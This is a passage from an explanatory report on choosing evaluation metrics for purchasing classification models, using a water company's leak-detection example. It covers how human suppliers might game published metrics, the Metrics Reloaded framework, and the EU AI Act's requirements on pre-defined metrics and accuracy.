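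Chance also affects whether a model meets a limit. A model with a true miss rate of 10% has only a 58% chance of missing 10 or fewer failures out of 100. The company could instead require the upper end of a confidence interval to be below the limit. Model B would pass that test with a limit of 20%, because its 10 misses are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 16%.

A limit may also become a target. Manheim cites the cap on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to record the hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, so some crews may now work longer than before. Similarly, a supplier that only has to keep misses below 20% could raise its alarm threshold until its model missed 19%. If the company uses the limit only to exclude models and ranks the rest by cost, the supplier gains nothing by raising the threshold when the extra misses cost more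 than the visits saved.

Reporting several scores shows how models differ, but it doesn't settle which is best. Model A scores higher than model B on accuracy, precision (67% against 23%) and F1. Model B scores higher only on recall (90% against 40%). If the company chose the model that led on the most scores, it would choose A and pay more than twice as much as with B at any cost ratio in its range.

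Researchers sometimes defend familiar scores because they allow comparison between studies. That is a good reason to publish the scores, but not to choose models by them. Publishing the four counts in the confusion matrix is even better, because readers can then calculate any common score or apply their own cost ratio. The company could use its limit to exclude models, rank the rest by cost, and report the familiar scores for information. It should keep the number of limits small, because each one may exclude every candidate.

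### Metrics Reloaded

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Methods* in 2024) presents the most developed system for matching scores to problems, designed for biomedical images. The user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties that matter for choosing a score. It covers what the user cares about, the objects in the images, the data and the model's output. A decision tree then leads from these answers to a set of scores, and further guidance covers how to apply them.

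For a model that classifies images of skin lesions, the tree would work roughly as follows:

- If some mistakes are worse than others, it recommends expected cost.
- If the decision rule comes from weighing benefits against harms, it recommends net benefit.
- It adds a score that covers many thresholds, usually AUC, and optionally a score for each class, such as F-beta.
- If the user needs reliable probabilities, it adds a measure of calibration.

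The system also prevents some mistakes unrelated to costs. For instance, teams often evaluate a model with the same measure they used to train it. Maier-Hein and colleagues advise choosing the evaluation score from the medical problem alone. If a surgeon needs to know where a tumour ends, the score should include errors at the boundary, however the model was trained.

The fingerprint records that errors have unequal costs, but the user still has to supply the costs. The recommended set may also contain scores that rank models differently, as AUC and expected cost can. A team using the system for a purchase would need to decide beforehand which score it will use to choose.

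### Scores that suppliers know in advance

If suppliers know the cost formula, they may try to exploit it. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining, before adopting a metric, how people could cheat. Suppose the water company counted each alarm once, however long it lasted. A supplier could leave an alarm on for months, which would cover any failure in that time and count as at most one false alarm. Counting every week in which the alarm is on removes this advantage. An electricity company would look for inflated forecasts that make its reserves appear smaller.

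Manheim also discusses secret metrics, random weights and metrics chosen after the event. These make cheating harder, but they can seem unfair, and secret metrics tend not to stay secret as people work out what the evaluators want. The arrangement used in school tests may be better, since pupils know the subject but not the questions. The water company could likewise publish its cost range, limits and selection rule while keeping the test cases secret, and use new cases each time. It could also announce that it will draw r at random from the published range after suppliers have submitted all the models. This would discourage suppliers from tuning their models to one ratio, though a close choice, such as between B and C, could then depend on luck.

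Adding more scores helps only if suppliers can't exploit them all in the same way. Manheim gives the example of testing pupils in more subjects, which doesn't stop those who cheat in exams. Similarly, five scores calculated on leaked test cases are no safer than one.

Fixing the score before comparing models also limits the influence of the team's own preferences. Suppose two models are equally good, and each of four unrelated scores is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that at least one score favours the team's preferred model is then 15 in 16. Real scores are related, so the true chance is lower, but a team that picks its score after seeing the results can often justify the model it already wanted.

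This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that fixing scores in advance leads to better choices. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method can show numerically that one set of metrics is better than another. They required more than 75% agreement among experts, and also relied on public feedback and worked examples. Ali and colleagues tested whether the estimated ratios matched people's preferences, not whether they led to better models. Nobody seems to have published a proper trial, which would give several teams the same candidate models, ask half the teams to fix the score first, and compare the costs of the chosen models' errors in use.

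### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act will make part of this procedure compulsory for high-risk systems, those that can significantly affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers, the organisations that market these systems, to test them before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Because the metrics must be defined first, providers cannot choose the score after seeing the final results. They must also review the risks regularly and reduce them to a level judged acceptable.

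The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must state that level and the metrics they used in the instructions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that accuracy here means how well a system does its job, not the share of right answers. Providers must justify their metrics in the technical documentation and report accuracy for relevant groups of people.

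The Act doesn't prescribe any metric or mention a cost ratio, and most providers may assess their own compliance. A provider could still choose a poor score, as long as it did so early and gave a reason. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a melanoma app advertised as 99.8% accurate. In the general population, a system that never detected melanoma could be roughly as accurate. A regulator could reject plain accuracy as inappropriate for such an app, but there is no case law yet. A European standard on accuracy was still in draft in January 2026, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to leave the hard value judgements to providers.

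"Probabilistic thresholds" is also unclear, because Article 9 doesn't define the term. It could mean the predicted probability at which a system raises an alarm, or a pass mark such as 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 20%. A provider would be wise to write down both.

None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in education and law enforcement. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.
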